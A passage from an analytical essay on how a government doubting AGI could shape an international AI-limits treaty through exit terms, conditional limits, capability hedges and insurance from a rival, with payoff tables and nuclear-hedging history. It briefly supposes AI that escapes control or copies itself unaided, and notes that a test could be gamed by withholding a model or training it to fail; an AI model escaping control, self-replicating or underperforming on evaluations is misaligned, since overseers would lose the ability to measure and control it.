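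So unequal notice works in theory, but the rival would have to wait a year after the doubter began training beyond the limits before it could do the same. A rival that expects AGI to be decisive would find this very hard to accept. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* argues that a state expecting to become more powerful gives something up when it agrees to terms that make leaving difficult. The rival would want large concessions in return for such terms, and the doubter, which expects no shift in power, would see no reason to make them.

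Twelve months' notice for both sides is a more realistic request. It is also the default in international law when states may leave a treaty that sets no notice period, though *Exit Clauses* (Huysmans and Crombez, 2016) reports that more than half of the agreements in one sample set a different period. On these figures, it would cut the rival's lead from 20 months to 12 without the doubter asking for special treatment. The doubter would lose nothing by waiting a year too, because it would need that year to build.

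### Why a change of mind is not enough

A treaty with no exit clause would be very hard to leave lawfully. Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can withdraw from such a treaty only if the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. A state that doubts AGI might then turn to Article 62, which covers a "fundamental change of circumstances". That article applies only if the parties did not foresee the change, the original circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms "the extent of obligations still to be performed".

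Discovering that AGI matters would probably fail all of these tests. The rival proposed the limits because it expected AGI to matter, so the parties would have foreseen the discovery. AGI's unimportance could hardly have been an essential basis for the parties' consent when one of them believed the opposite. The doubter's obligations would also stay the same. It would still have to keep its training runs below the ceiling, even if it regretted the promise more. More fundamentally, the circumstances might not have changed at all. AGI would have been just as important on the day of signing, when the government wrongly doubted it.

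The International Court of Justice rejected a somewhat similar argument in 1997. Hungary wanted to end a 1977 treaty with Czechoslovakia to build dams on the Danube, partly because the project had become less profitable and scientists had learned more about its effects on the environment. The court found that the parties could have foreseen advances in environmental knowledge, and that the changes did not radically transform what Hungary had to do. Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, writes that claims of changed circumstances are generally interpreted narrowly, so most states that act on them alone are in breach. Huysmans and Crombez note that legal scholars disagree about whether Article 62 works in practice.

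Article 48 of the convention, on errors, would not help much either. It lets a state cancel its consent if it was mistaken about a fact essential to that consent, but not if the circumstances should have alerted it to the mistake. A rival's anxious negotiating to stop AGI would be a fairly clear warning that the state's doubt might be wrong.

Finke thinks Article 62 is more likely to apply if a country outside the treaty gains a realistic chance of overtaking the signatories. That would at least be a new event. A state that doubts AGI and wants to be free to change its mind needs to write that freedom into the treaty.

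### The withdrawal article in the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has no time limit and allows withdrawal only on very harsh terms. A state can withdraw because of extraordinary events on 12 months' notice, but it must spend those months proving that it will be unable to build dangerous AI afterwards. It must also hand over or permanently disable its larger chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment, under supervision. If it later tries to build superintelligence, the remaining members may sabotage the project, seize its chips or, as a last resort, attack its facilities.

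If a doubting state left the agreement after years of putting AI into factories, hospitals and offices, it would lose much of the computing power that runs those systems. Leaving would therefore mean giving up the ordinary AI it had always valued as well as the frontier AI it now wanted.

The article's main attraction is that the rival would face the same terms. A state that must surrender its chips during the notice period has no head start when the period ends. The doubter would give up an exit it would probably use too late to close one that the rival might use well. On the figures above, that is a good exchange if the article works.

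It might not work against a great power, because the rival's chips would be on its own territory, protected by its own armed forces. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme after it left the NPT in 2003. They mention stronger measures, such as letting American and Chinese officials permanently shut down each other's clusters, making chips that need regular approval from several countries, or keeping important equipment in third countries. Without something like this, the article could tightly bind a weak state that doubts AGI but barely constrain a strong rival.

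### Exceeding a limit because someone else has

A state may not need to leave a treaty if it can respond in proportion to whatever worries it. In the London Naval Treaty of 1930, the United States, Britain and Japan agreed limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines that France and Italy refused to accept. Britain worried about French and Italian shipbuilding. Article 21, known as the escalator clause, let any of the three exceed its limits if it thought an outsider's shipbuilding threatened its security. It had to tell the others how much it would add and why, and they could then make proportionate increases.

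Britain used the clause in 1936 to keep about 40,000 tons of old destroyers it would otherwise have had to scrap. The treaty stayed in force until it expired at the end of that year. A successor treaty, which Japan did not join, had a similar clause. In 1938, after Japan refused to say what battleships it was building, Britain, France and the United States used that clause to raise their battleship limit from 35,000 tons to 45,000. The clause allowed this, but the three governments knew too little about the ship they were trying to match, the much larger *Yamato*, which Japan was building in secret.

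An AI treaty could let the doubter exceed the ceiling by as much as an outsider had, or by as much as the rival had if inspectors caught it cheating. This would remove the strongest argument for short notice, because signatories could respond to an outsider without leaving. It would also stop one small violation from ending the treaty. But permission to build is of little use to a state that can't build quickly, whereas in the British case the ships already existed. If a third country crossed the ceiling and every signatory could follow, the rival would do so first, and the doubter would have helped give it a lawful head start. A proportionate increase would preserve the rival's advantage, as a fixed ratio would. The doubter could ask that only the state with fewer chips be allowed to respond at once while the other waits several months, but the rival would object to this as much as to unequal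 notice.

The clause also needs a trigger that both sides would recognise. If a state may act whenever it believes its security is at risk, as in 1930, the rival can use a doubtful report about a third country as an excuse to act. But a state that must have proof before acting may have to wait until the third country has finished.

### Limits that begin only when danger appears

The terms discussed so far assume that the limits start when the treaty does. A conditional treaty would leave most development alone until AI was close to being dangerous. A 2025 opinion article in the South China Morning Post proposed one for the United States and China, arguing that it would solve the problem of timing. Some company heads expected AGI in two or three years and sceptics thought it could take a decade, but both could sign a treaty that restricted nothing until the threat was near.

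*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) gives a fuller version. Developers whose training runs passed a computation threshold would have to submit to audits of their models, security and management. Government AI safety institutes, which test advanced models, would set and revise the threshold and examine models during training. If they judged a model's risk unacceptable, the state responsible for the model would have to pause its development. The rules would cover military and civilian projects, and the treaty would need both the United States and China. Other proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed would begin regulation at thresholds ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 operations.

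This looks like an excellent arrangement for a state that doubts AGI. If AGI never comes close, the state has to accept little beyond audits. If its government changes its mind before the danger signs appear, it can start building without leaving the treaty or waiting out a notice period.

However, the rival gets the same freedom and is more likely to use it. Suppose the rival spends two years building towards the trigger while the doubter works on applications, and the doubter's lag grows from seven months to two years. On the earlier formula, the gap in task length would grow from about fourfold to about a hundredfold. Once the rival had to pause, the doubter could keep building up to the same level, so it might eventually catch up. But the rival could benefit from using its most advanced model in the meantime, unless the pause covered that too.

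The doubter would also depend on other countries' tests. Scholefield and colleagues explain that safety institutes may be able to examine the inner workings only of models built in their own countries, so each would have to accept the others' results. The rival's own institute would then decide whether the rival had to stop. The tests are also not very reliable. Britain's institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe, and a model that scores well on a test of dangerous knowledge may still be unable to help anyone build a weapon. A rival that wanted to continue could usually find grounds to dispute an alarming result. The doubter would need inspectors with full access to the rival's models, and would have to decide in advance which signs should count.

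Even perfect tests would leave a gap in the treaty. Scholefield and colleagues propose pausing models that might escape control, malfunction or help criminals. An AGI that did none of these things and reliably obeyed the government that owned it could pass every audit and still give that government a decisive advantage. To guard against that, the doubter would have to negotiate a term that also paused any AI too powerful for one state to hold alone, however safe it was.

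## Keeping the ability to catch up while the limits hold

The right to leave a treaty helps a state only if that state can build frontier AI after it leaves. A state that doubts AGI could therefore sign the treaty and keep some capacity of its own as a hedge in case it is wrong. It could maintain trained researchers, permitted research, chips and powered sites that run applications, domestic chip production, or a small team that studies frontier methods.

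### How much time the hedges save

A state needs both a site and a team before it can train a frontier model. It can prepare them at the same time, so the slower one sets the date:

months to a frontier model = decision delay + the longer of site time and team time + training time

Suppose the limits collapse without notice. On the earlier figures, the state would need three months to decide, 12 to build a data centre and 14 to train a model with a seventh of the rival's chips. For illustration, this example also assumes that a state whose specialists have taken other jobs needs 24 months to rebuild a team.

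| What the doubter has kept | Decision | Preparation | Training | Total months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No site and no team | 3 | 24 | 14 | 41 |
| A site but no team | 3 | 24 | 14 | 41 |
| A team but no site | 3 | 12 | 14 | 29 |
| A site and a team | 3 | 0 | 14 | 17 |
| A site, a team and twice the chips | 3 | 0 | 7 | 10 |

Keeping a team of specialists saves 12 months, and keeping a data centre as well saves another 12. A data centre alone saves no time, because it would stand idle while the government looked for people to use it. A government that kept its data centre but let its specialists leave could easily think it was much safer than it was.

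The next table compares the five hedges. The costs are rough estimates, based on an assumed $500,000 a year per researcher and $3 an hour per chip.

| Hedge | Time saved | Cost | Under the MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained researchers | 12 months, or 24 with a site | About $100 million a year for 200 people | Free to work on applications, under monitoring |
| Permitted research | None directly, but keeps the team in practice | Under $1 million in chip time for a run just below the ceiling | Larger runs need approval and may use only approved methods |
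| Chips and powered sites | 12 months with a team, plus 7 if chips double | Low if applications already pay for them | Legal in monitored facilities |
| Domestic chip production | Possibly a decade if foreign supplies stop | More than $10 billion for one advanced factory | Legal, but output may be capped and improvements banned |
| A small team studying frontier methods | Perhaps two months of indecision, and more if methods have changed | About $15 million a year for 30 people | Legal for inspection and safety testing, but not for developing banned methods |

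The research team need not be large. Scher and colleagues count 199 authors on the paper for DeepSeek-V3, and 177 and 168 on the papers for two other leading Chinese models. A government could employ 200 such people on medical or industrial AI. Under the draft, American and Chinese officials could interview them and track where they worked. Replacing them would be harder, because the draft forbids signatories to teach prohibited research. If a tenth of the team left each year, only about 70 would remain after ten years, and the limits might last much longer.

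Permitted research would slow the loss of skill, and the draft's technical body could let developers of medical or self-driving systems exceed the training ceiling. But American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve every run above 10^22 operations in writing, and they could examine all the code and data. The rival could refuse a run that looked too useful as practice, and would learn much from those it approved.

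The treaty would give the doubter some help in preparing its chips for a catch-up effort, since China would have 120 days to gather its scattered clusters into declared facilities. But the technical body could slow the connections between the chips, because running a model needs much less bandwidth than training one. The doubter would then have to replace those connections before it could train models there. It would also lose the chips if it withdrew lawfully, so they would help it catch up mainly if the treaty collapsed or the rival broke it.

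Chip production matters most if the treaty lasts a long time. Scher and colleagues think that if governments dismantled existing chips and their supply chain, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild them. Their draft treaty lets production continue but bans research on better AI chips and ways of making them. The executive council could cap annual output to prevent a rapid breakout, and would have to agree unanimously before one member sold chipmaking machines to another. A state that was behind in chipmaking when it signed would probably stay behind, which could hurt China more than the ceiling on training.

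The small team could fill posts that the treaty would already require. Each signatory would need an agency that stayed in touch with researchers working near the banned fields, and would send a representative to the division that decides what the ban covers. Even a government that doubted AGI would do better to fill these posts with its best specialists than with whoever was available, because the specialists could tell ministers quickly what a violation meant. They might also notice that training methods had improved. If the rival had secretly halved the computation a frontier model needs, a doubter still using the old methods would take 28 months to train one, instead of 14 with the new methods.

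### Whether a hedge is worth the money

The earlier payoff table can include a fourth choice, signing and keeping a hedge. The payoffs are again illustrative, with the same 5% chance of a decisive AGI and even odds on the limits.

| Choice | AGI not decisive | Decisive, limits hold | Decisive, limits fail | Largest regret | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign without a hedge | +2 | −10 | −70 | 40 | −0.1 |
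| Sign with a hedge | +1 | −11 | −40 | 10 | −0.325 |

The hedge lowers the payoff by 1 whenever the state does not need it. If the limits fail, it reduces the loss from 70 to 40, because the state starts late but can still compete. The best payoffs in the three columns are +2, −10 and, from racing, −30, so the regrets for signing with a hedge are 1, 1 and 10. Before the hedge was added, racing had the lowest maximum regret, at 20. Signing with a hedge lowers that to 10 and is now the minimax-regret choice.

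The expected value is 0.95 × 1 − 0.025 × 11 − 0.025 × 40, or −0.325, which is slightly worse than signing without a hedge. To find where the hedge starts to pay, let f be the probability that AGI is decisive and the limits also fail. The hedge gains 30 in that case and costs 1 in every other, so it pays if:

30f > 1 − f

So f must be more than 1/31, or about 3.2%. The probability that AGI is decisive must be more than about 6.5% if the limits have a 50% chance of failing, and more than about 13% if they have a 25% chance.

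A government that puts the probability at 5% will therefore decide not to buy this protection, and by its own estimate it will be right, because the protection is worth only 0.77 to it and the price is 1. More confident doubters will think only smaller hedges worth buying, and a government that puts the probability at 1% would pay only about 0.15 for this one. If the true probability is 20%, both governments have turned down a hedge worth an average of 2.1 more than its cost.

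An adviser can get around this by asking ministers for a range instead of a single figure. With the ranges used earlier, signing with a hedge has an average regret of at most 2.35, compared with 6 without one. The adviser can also choose hedges that the government wants for other reasons.

China's "AI+" policy already gives it such reasons. *China's AI Strategy* (Rinehart, 2025) describes an April 2025 Politburo study session at which Xi Jinping asked for coordinated construction of computing infrastructure and for AI education at every level of schooling. A state following that policy would get chips, power and engineers even if it doubted AGI. It would still have to pay separately for people who could train a frontier model, since factories and hospitals have little use for them.

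### Why copying the leader is a poor hedge

A government that doubts AGI may think it already has a free hedge, because it can wait for someone else to build AGI and then copy it, a strategy called fast following. The leader pays for all the failed experiments, and the follower repeats only the one that worked. If one approach in ten succeeds and each costs the same to try, the follower spends a tenth as much. It can learn what worked from papers, former employees, downloadable models and the leader's products. Martin Chorzempa told Thompson that Chinese laboratories also expect to use American solutions to alignment and security problems.

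But copying the leader works only while the leader keeps advancing where others can see. If the leader obeys the limits, the follower can catch up to the level the limits allow, but then it has nobody to copy. That does no harm until the limits end, when the follower must find the next advance for itself. Its researchers may be excellent at reproducing results but have little practice in choosing which approaches to try.

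If the leader carries on in secret, the follower has nothing to copy and doesn't know it is falling behind. If the treaty breaks down openly, the leader can stop publishing, close its models to foreign users and block chip sales. The follower would then have to learn through its own trial and error, with fewer chips.

A state can keep what the leader has already released. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 operations by mid-2025, and anyone can download many of them. Nobody can recall those copies, and the draft treaty would let their owners train them further with up to 10^23 operations. An archive of models, code and training notes would cost very little. It would become outdated, though, so it would help more if the treaty failed after two years than after 20.

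### What Sweden and Japan kept

States have hedged in this way over nuclear weapons. In the 1960s, people feared that dozens of countries would build the bomb. Levite's *Never Say Never Again* gives nuclear hedging as part of the reason they didn't, and defines it as a national strategy "lying between nuclear pursuit and nuclear rollback". Hedging depends on latency, which Pilat's *Exploring Nuclear Latency* describes as having many or all of the technologies, facilities, materials and skills for a weapon without fully building one. The skills include tacit knowledge, which people gain by practice and can't easily write down.

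Sweden began studying nuclear weapons in 1945. In 1949 a government-controlled energy company agreed with Sweden's defence research institute to build reactors and a plant for making weapons-grade plutonium, according to Physics Today's *Getting Rid of the Swedish Bomb*. But the country was divided over the bomb, and in 1958 parliament allowed only research on defence against nuclear attack, called "protection research". The aim was to keep "freedom of action" until Sweden was ready to decide.

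By 1965 Swedish planners had cut their estimate of the time from decision to production from seven years to five and a half. Jonter (2001), in *Sweden and the Bomb*, reports that they mainly credited rapid progress in nuclear energy. Civilian work had shortened the time needed to build a bomb, and a state that keeps training AI for factories and hospitals might hope for a similar effect.

The military wanted to prepare more directly by doing some construction work and storing raw materials. It estimated this would cost 50 million kronor, about 2.6% of the 1,950 million it expected a force of 100 weapons to cost. In 1966 the government rejected the defence institute's plan for preparatory research and gave it half the money it had asked for, to spend on other purposes.

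*The Swedish Plans to Acquire Nuclear Weapons, 1945-1968* (Jonter, 2010) concludes that when Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, its programme could have produced weapons within a few years. Sweden then lost that ability. The defence institute closed its plutonium laboratory by 1972 and moved staff into materials research, and many of its nuclear researchers began working on disarmament. According to the specialist blog Arms Control Wonk (2009), Sweden had most of the facilities for making and processing nuclear fuel in 1969 and closed most of them over the next 25 years. Protection research continued into the 1990s, so Sweden still had people who understood other countries' weapons long after it had lost the means to build its own.

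The United States had also weakened the hedge, perhaps on purpose. It sold enriched uranium very cheaply, on condition that it could inspect how buyers used it. Sweden had planned to use a reactor at Marviken for both electricity and weapons, but fuelling it with American uranium would have ruled out the weapons. Glenn Seaborg, who ran the American atomic energy agency, denied any political motive, though the US government had decided in 1960 to try to stop Sweden getting the bomb. A rival could do something similar with AI by selling the doubter cheap access to its models and monitored chips until the doubter's own suppliers went out of business.

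Japan has kept much more for much longer. *Japan's Nuclear Hedge* (Samuels and Schoff, 2013) quotes a 1969 foreign ministry study that recommended keeping "the economic and technical potential for the production of nuclear weapons" whether or not Japan joined the treaty. Japan signed in 1970 but did not ratify until 1976, after the United States had given it much more freedom to reprocess spent fuel, which yields plutonium. By 2013 it had kept a fairly quick route to a bomb open for four decades. It was the only state without nuclear weapons that could carry out every stage of the fuel cycle, and it did so under international inspection.

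The civilian energy programme bore most of the cost, so it is hard to say what Japan paid for the hedge itself. Japan stockpiled plutonium and persisted with a type of reactor that other countries had abandoned as too expensive and dangerous. The hedge also depended on a commercial industry, which suffered badly after the Fukushima accident in 2011.

Japan seems to have gained some influence in return. Albessard (2022), in *Japan's Nuclear Latency*, argues that Tokyo uses the implicit threat of building a bomb to restrain China and North Korea and to get stronger guarantees from the United States. Ford (2024), in *Nuclear "Latency" and its Discontents*, calls latency a slippery idea but accepts that being close to a weapon appears to deter others somewhat. A state that could catch up quickly in AI would likewise be harder to threaten with ending the treaty.

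These cases show that a state can renounce a weapon and keep a hedge for decades if its civilian economy pays for most of it. They are much weaker evidence that the hedge would work, since neither country has had to use it. Japan also had an American promise of nuclear protection, which Samuels and Schoff treat as half of its hedge, and a state that doubts AGI may have no such ally. Nuclear knowledge also stays useful longer than AI knowledge. A bomb design from 1965 would still work today, while a team that knew only the AI methods of ten years ago would be badly out of date.

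### When a hedge looks like cheating

If the doubting state keeps the ability to catch up, a rival may think it is preparing to break the treaty. Levite and Dalton explain in *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold* that governments facing a state that could soon build a nuclear weapon have to establish what it intends as well as which pieces it holds. A good record does not settle the question of intent. Dalton (2019) describes two East Asian states that work actively against the spread of nuclear weapons and still attract regular speculation that they will seek their own.

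Sweden gave others some reason for suspicion. Jonter found that Sweden's defence institute went beyond protection research at least a few times. In 1960, for example, it commissioned a detailed study of plutonium production. In 1963 Seaborg asked a Swedish scientist whether the country planned to make nuclear weapons. The scientist replied that Sweden had no weapons programme, but that protection research would be useful if it ever decided to start one. A team studying frontier AI to detect cheating would likewise have to say that its state had no programme to develop frontier AI, but that the team's research would be useful if the state started one.

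The rival may then want a hedge of its own, but it would gain less from one than the doubter. On the earlier figures, the rival could already train a frontier model in two months, while the doubter could cut its total from 41 months to 17. Still, if both sides could break out quickly, inspectors would have less time to respond to a violation, and each government would have more reason to act on a rumour.

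How much this matters depends on whether anyone could control AGI. If a decisive AGI is controllable, the hedge is worth having even if it makes the treaty less stable. With a hedge, the doubter's average payoff is −40 even if the limits are certain to fail, which is the same as its payoff without a hedge when the limits have an even chance of failing. If nobody can control AGI, however, the hedge can't reduce the loss of 100 and may help to cause it. Suppose the hedge raises the chance that the limits fail from 50% to 60%. The doubter's average payoff then rises by 11.6 if AGI is controllable and falls by 10.6 if it is not. A government would need to think AGI about as likely to be controllable as not before such a hedge was worth having.

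The usual reply is to declare the hedge and let inspectors see it. Japan did this with its nuclear plants, and Sweden later submitted the history of its weapons research to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Under the MIRI draft, signatories would register their chip clusters, update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A rival that could count the doubter's chips and interview its researchers would have less reason to suspect a secret programme. The doubter could ask for the same access to its rival, and would need that access more than the rival would.

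Inspection works best for chips and buildings but badly for knowledge, because a researcher can use the same skills to check a treaty or to break it. It also can't reassure a rival that is worried about the declared capacity itself. If the doubter can build a frontier model 17 months after the limits end, accurate inspection will confirm that, and the rival may respond by demanding a cap on chips or the closure of a laboratory.

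Declaring the chips held as a hedge also makes them easier to destroy. Scher and colleagues want governments to gather chips in known facilities partly because other states could then disable them more easily. The doubter would be relying on those chips just when a rival that had broken the treaty had the most reason to attack them. Dispersing the chips would protect them better, but it would slow the doubter's training and look much more like cheating.

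## What insurance from the rival would cost

A state that can't afford a hedge, or whose hedge would alarm its rival, could ask the rival to carry some of the risk instead. An insurance term in the treaty would oblige the rival to give the doubter something if a specified event occurred. In return the doubter would give a premium, probably a concession elsewhere in the negotiations. On the earlier figures, if the limits fail, a payout of 30 would raise the doubter's result from −70 to −40, the same improvement as the hedge gave.

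The doubting state and its rival may struggle to agree on terms for insurance because, unlike insurance companies and homeowners, who roughly agree on how often houses burn down, they disagree about how likely AGI is.

### Events both sides could check

Both governments must be able to recognise the insured event, and it must happen early enough for the payout to be useful. Tan makes a similar point about collateral from AI developers. Because there might be nobody left to pay after a catastrophe, developers would lose the collateral for deploying an AGI without independent safety certification, even if no harm followed. The model for this is the catastrophe bond for cyberattacks, which pays out according to measurable features of an incident.

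The easiest event to define is the rival training a model above the ceiling. An insurance term could borrow two rules from the MIRI draft. Scher and colleagues would count arithmetic operations in two ways and use the higher figure, so a developer could not get under the ceiling by switching to less precise arithmetic. They would also presume that any unauthorised training above the limits was an attempt to build superintelligence. With the same presumption, the doubter could claim its payout without proving what the rival intended.

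Somebody would still have to find a training run above the ceiling, and the rival might not need one. If the ban on research failed and algorithms kept improving threefold a year, then after four years the rival could stay just below the ceiling, owe nothing, and still train a model that would take about 8 × 10^25 operations today.

A second possible event is that the limits lapse while the rival leads. Everyone would know the date, but the two governments would need a way to measure who was ahead. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could keep the ability to restrain AI, recommends that states share the locations of their major data centres and updates on their internal AI capabilities as groundwork for verification. The two governments could use the same information to settle an insurance claim. A cruder rule would be that whichever state had more registered chips on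 the last day of the limits would pay the other.

A payout triggered by an agreed test of AI would most closely match what the doubter wants to insure against. Finke gives examples of abilities that a treaty might restrict, such as an AI copying itself unaided or doing a large fraction of today's mental work. But nobody has defined such abilities in a way that would withstand deliberate manipulation. A rival that would owe a large payout if its model passed could withhold its best model from the test or train it to fail.

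The test could also measure the wrong thing. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, warns that AGI's arrival may not be a distinct event or an observable one, and that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and power. So the rival might owe 30 for a technology that had changed little. It might also gain a decisive advantage from specialised systems that the test did not cover.

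### What the rival could owe

| Form of cover | What the doubter would get | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Access to models | Use of the rival's best AI over the internet | The rival can restrict it or cut it off |
| Shared technology | Trained models, algorithms and methods | The rival gives up part of its lead for good |
| Computing capacity | Chips, or reserved time in the rival's data centres | Chips in the rival's territory stay under its control |
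| Money | Cash or a share of AI profits | Nobody may be willing to sell what the doubter needs |
| Military assurances | Promises of protection, or not to attack | Hard to enforce against a much stronger state |

The first four follow the forms of benefit sharing in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a 2025 paper by Dennis, Manning and colleagues for the Centre for the Governance of AI.

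Access to the rival's models would keep a doubter's hospitals and factories competitive, at least while relations were good. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) warns that suppliers of frontier AI could steal data from dependent states, restrict their service or withhold the most advanced capabilities. Access is therefore least reliable in a confrontation, when the doubter would need it most.

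A copy of the trained model would be much better insurance, since the rival couldn't take it back. For the same reason, the rival would be reluctant to hand it over. In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) cautions that a state could leave an agreement and keep the models and computing power it had received. Dennis and colleagues add that sharing technology can make a race more likely, because a state that was too far behind to compete may decide it now has a chance.

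At the $3 an hour per chip assumed earlier, renting 81,000 H100s for a year, about the estimated capacity of Huawei's Horinger site, would cost $2.1 billion, which a great power could easily afford. But the rival would also be giving up some of its advantage, which Americans who expect AGI to matter value highly. Anthropic has argued for tighter export controls to defend the American lead in computing power, and CNAS recommends that the United States ensure its technology does not aid China's AI development.

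Military assurances could start on the day of signing. The rival might promise never to use AI against the doubting state's nuclear forces, or extend protection to a smaller state. The rival gives up little by promising not to attack if it has no plans to do so.

### Why the two sides can't agree on a price

Let X be the payout, p the doubter's probability that the insured event will happen, and q the rival's. Let k be how much more the doubter would value a unit of help in that event than it values a unit today. If the payout costs the rival X, then:

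lowest premium the rival will accept = q × X

highest premium the doubter will offer = p × k × X

They can agree only if k is at least q/p.

In this example, the insurance pays out if AI passes the agreed test. The doubter gives AI a 5% chance of passing and the rival gives it 50%. For a payout of 30, the rival wants a premium of 15. A doubter that values help equally whether or not AI has passed (k = 1) will offer 1.5. To agree to the rival's premium, it would have to value help ten times as much once AI had passed.

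That is a demanding condition. If the value of money to a country is inversely proportional to its income, k reaches 10 only when the country has lost nine-tenths of its income. A government that thinks AGI would be decisive but is decades away might accept a high k, but its p is very low. A government that expects AGI soon but thinks it will be an ordinary technology might have the same p as the rival, but it sees no loss to insure against and so has no reason to put k above 1.

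Going by the odds alone, the doubter would sell this insurance rather than buy it. It would expect a promise to pay the rival 30 to cost it only 1.5, and the rival might offer up to 15 for that promise. Suppose they settle on 8. If AI never passes the test, the doubter keeps the 8. If AI passes and the limits fail, the doubter owes 30 just as it learns how far behind it is, and its payoff falls from −70 to −92. Ministers would presumably see the danger in this bet. They might not see that signing away frontier AI for a fixed sum is a similar bet, in which they would collect the money now and bear the loss if AGI proved decisive.

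A different event can shrink the disagreement. The probabilities below are illustrative.

| Insured event | Doubter's probability | Rival's probability | k needed for a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI passes the agreed test | 5% | 50% | 10 |
| The limits lapse while the rival leads | 20% | 25% | 1.25 |
| The rival trains above the ceiling | 20% | 5% | 0.25 |

Treaties collapse for many reasons, so a government can expect this one to lapse without believing in AGI. But the rival itself decides whether to train above the ceiling. If it means to comply, it should expect almost never to pay out on insurance against its doing so, and it could offer that insurance very cheaply. A low price wouldn't prove the rival honest, however, because a rival that planned to cheat and expected to escape detection could offer the same terms.

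### Making the cover affordable

The doubter could refuse to sign without the cover. In the earlier bargaining example, the rival would pay up to 20 for the doubter's signature, so it could afford cover that it expected to cost 15. The doubter expected to lose 2 by signing and would value that cover at only 1.5, so it would want another 0.5 in some other form. Both governments would still prefer the treaty to no treaty.

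The doubter's finance ministry would probably prefer to take the 15 in cash, which by the government's own estimate would be worth ten times as much as the cover. Cash might even be the better choice if the government spent 1 of the 15 on the hedge described earlier. But a government that doubts AGI will be tempted to spend the money on something else, and a small state may have no useful hedge to buy.

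The rival would also have to pay for inspection out of its gains from the treaty, which would leave less for insurance. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) argues that two countries can finance verification from their gains from mutual restraint, and that cooperation is possible if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains. If the rival gained 20 and paid 8 for monitoring, it would have 12 left. It could then afford a payout of 24, but not 30.

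The doubter could also ask for things that are worth much more to it than they cost the rival. If each unit of benefit costs the rival only a tenth of a unit, its minimum premium falls from 15 to 1.5, exactly what the doubter will offer. Running extra copies of a finished model, sharing medical discoveries or sharing defences against cyberattacks might come close to this. Dennis and colleagues point out that the United States already shares data on objects in orbit with other governments, including China's, to prevent satellite collisions.

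The rival often loses little by sharing benefits because they leave its power intact. New medicines, for example, would be very welcome, but they would not restore the doubter's military position. Frontier algorithms might do more to restore it, but a rival that expected AGI to settle the contest would count every gain by the doubter as a loss of its own. If the rival lost twice what the doubter gained from them, it would want a premium of 30, as much as the payout.

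Reciprocal terms could remove the premium. Each state would owe the other 30 if inspectors found that it had trained above the ceiling. If each thinks it has a 5% chance of paying and the other has a 15% chance, each expects to receive 4.5 and pay 1.5. The difference in beliefs helps here because each government trusts itself more than it trusts the other.

Reciprocity works less well for the arrival of AGI, since the rival is likely to get there first. If the rival puts the chance of AGI at 50% and thinks it would win nine times in ten, its expected cost from a promise that the winner will pay the loser 30 is 12, only slightly better than 15.

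The doubter could also ask for a percentage of the rival's AI profits, and then nobody would need to test for AGI. A 5% share would be worth 1 if the profits were 20, and 30 if AGI raised them to 600. The two states would still disagree over the price, because the rival would expect to pay 15.5 on average, while the doubter would expect to receive only 2.45.

Tan gives the rival a reason of its own to share. In Tan's model, a state deploys AGI before its competitor once the value of AGI reaches:

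I / ((1 − 2S) × π)

where I is the cost of the project, S is the share that goes to whoever comes second, and π is the chance that the AGI is safe. With a cost of 10 and an 80% chance of safety, a state deploys once AGI is worth 12.5 if the loser gets nothing, but waits until it is worth 25 if the loser gets a quarter. If they split the value equally, neither has any reason to hurry. If a catastrophe would cost each of them 100, the loser would need a 40% share for both to wait as long as their joint interest required.

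A state that doubts AGI can't offer the rival much of this benefit, because the state probably wasn't going to race. It would have a stronger case for a large share if the rival thought the state might soon change its mind.

### Proposals to share the benefits of AI

Most published proposals for sharing AI's benefits are closer to wages than to insurance, because states receive something for as long as they comply, whether or not AGI arrives. Under O'Keefe's proposal, *Chips for Peace*, the United States and its allies would regulate frontier AI at home, share the benefits with other members and keep advanced chips from states that refused to join. A member that broke the rules could lose its access to chips and software.

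O'Keefe would let the recipients shape the offer. They might choose subsidised access to models, help in adapting them, dedicated computing capacity, training or cash. For a small state that doubts AGI, this would be quite good insurance, because if AI became more valuable, so would access to frontier models. It would suit China much less, because O'Keefe presents the plan partly as an alternative to Chinese development aid and leaves open whether non-democracies could join.

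*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) also focuses mainly on countries that might otherwise miss out. Dennis and colleagues, however, suggest that if the United States became extremely dominant in AI, it might share some benefits with rival states on strict conditions, to reassure them that their basic economic and security interests were safe. They expect this to be harder, both politically and for security. Several of the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed would instead set up a joint international laboratory, so that its members would own the frontier technology together.

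The most generous recent offer is Plan A, published in 2026 by the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group. *AI 2040* presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. The United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause AI development in 2035 once AI had reached the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. According to *A short summary of AI 2040*, frontier companies would have to publish their algorithms and give others access to their models. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, argues in the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) that superintelligence is probably only a few years away and that none of the default paths through it are safe.

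Plan A would be better than insurance for a state that doubts AGI. The state would learn the rival's methods as they developed, so it would have much less catching up to do if it later changed its mind. It also would not have to prove that a triggering event had occurred.

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that access to algorithms and time to catch up would attract China but make the deal unacceptable in Washington. A deal that preserved a decisive American advantage would look to Beijing like containment. The objection is stronger if China doubts AGI, because Washington would be giving up something it valued highly to a government that saw little use for it. American negotiators would surely offer something they valued less first.

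### Articles IV and V of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

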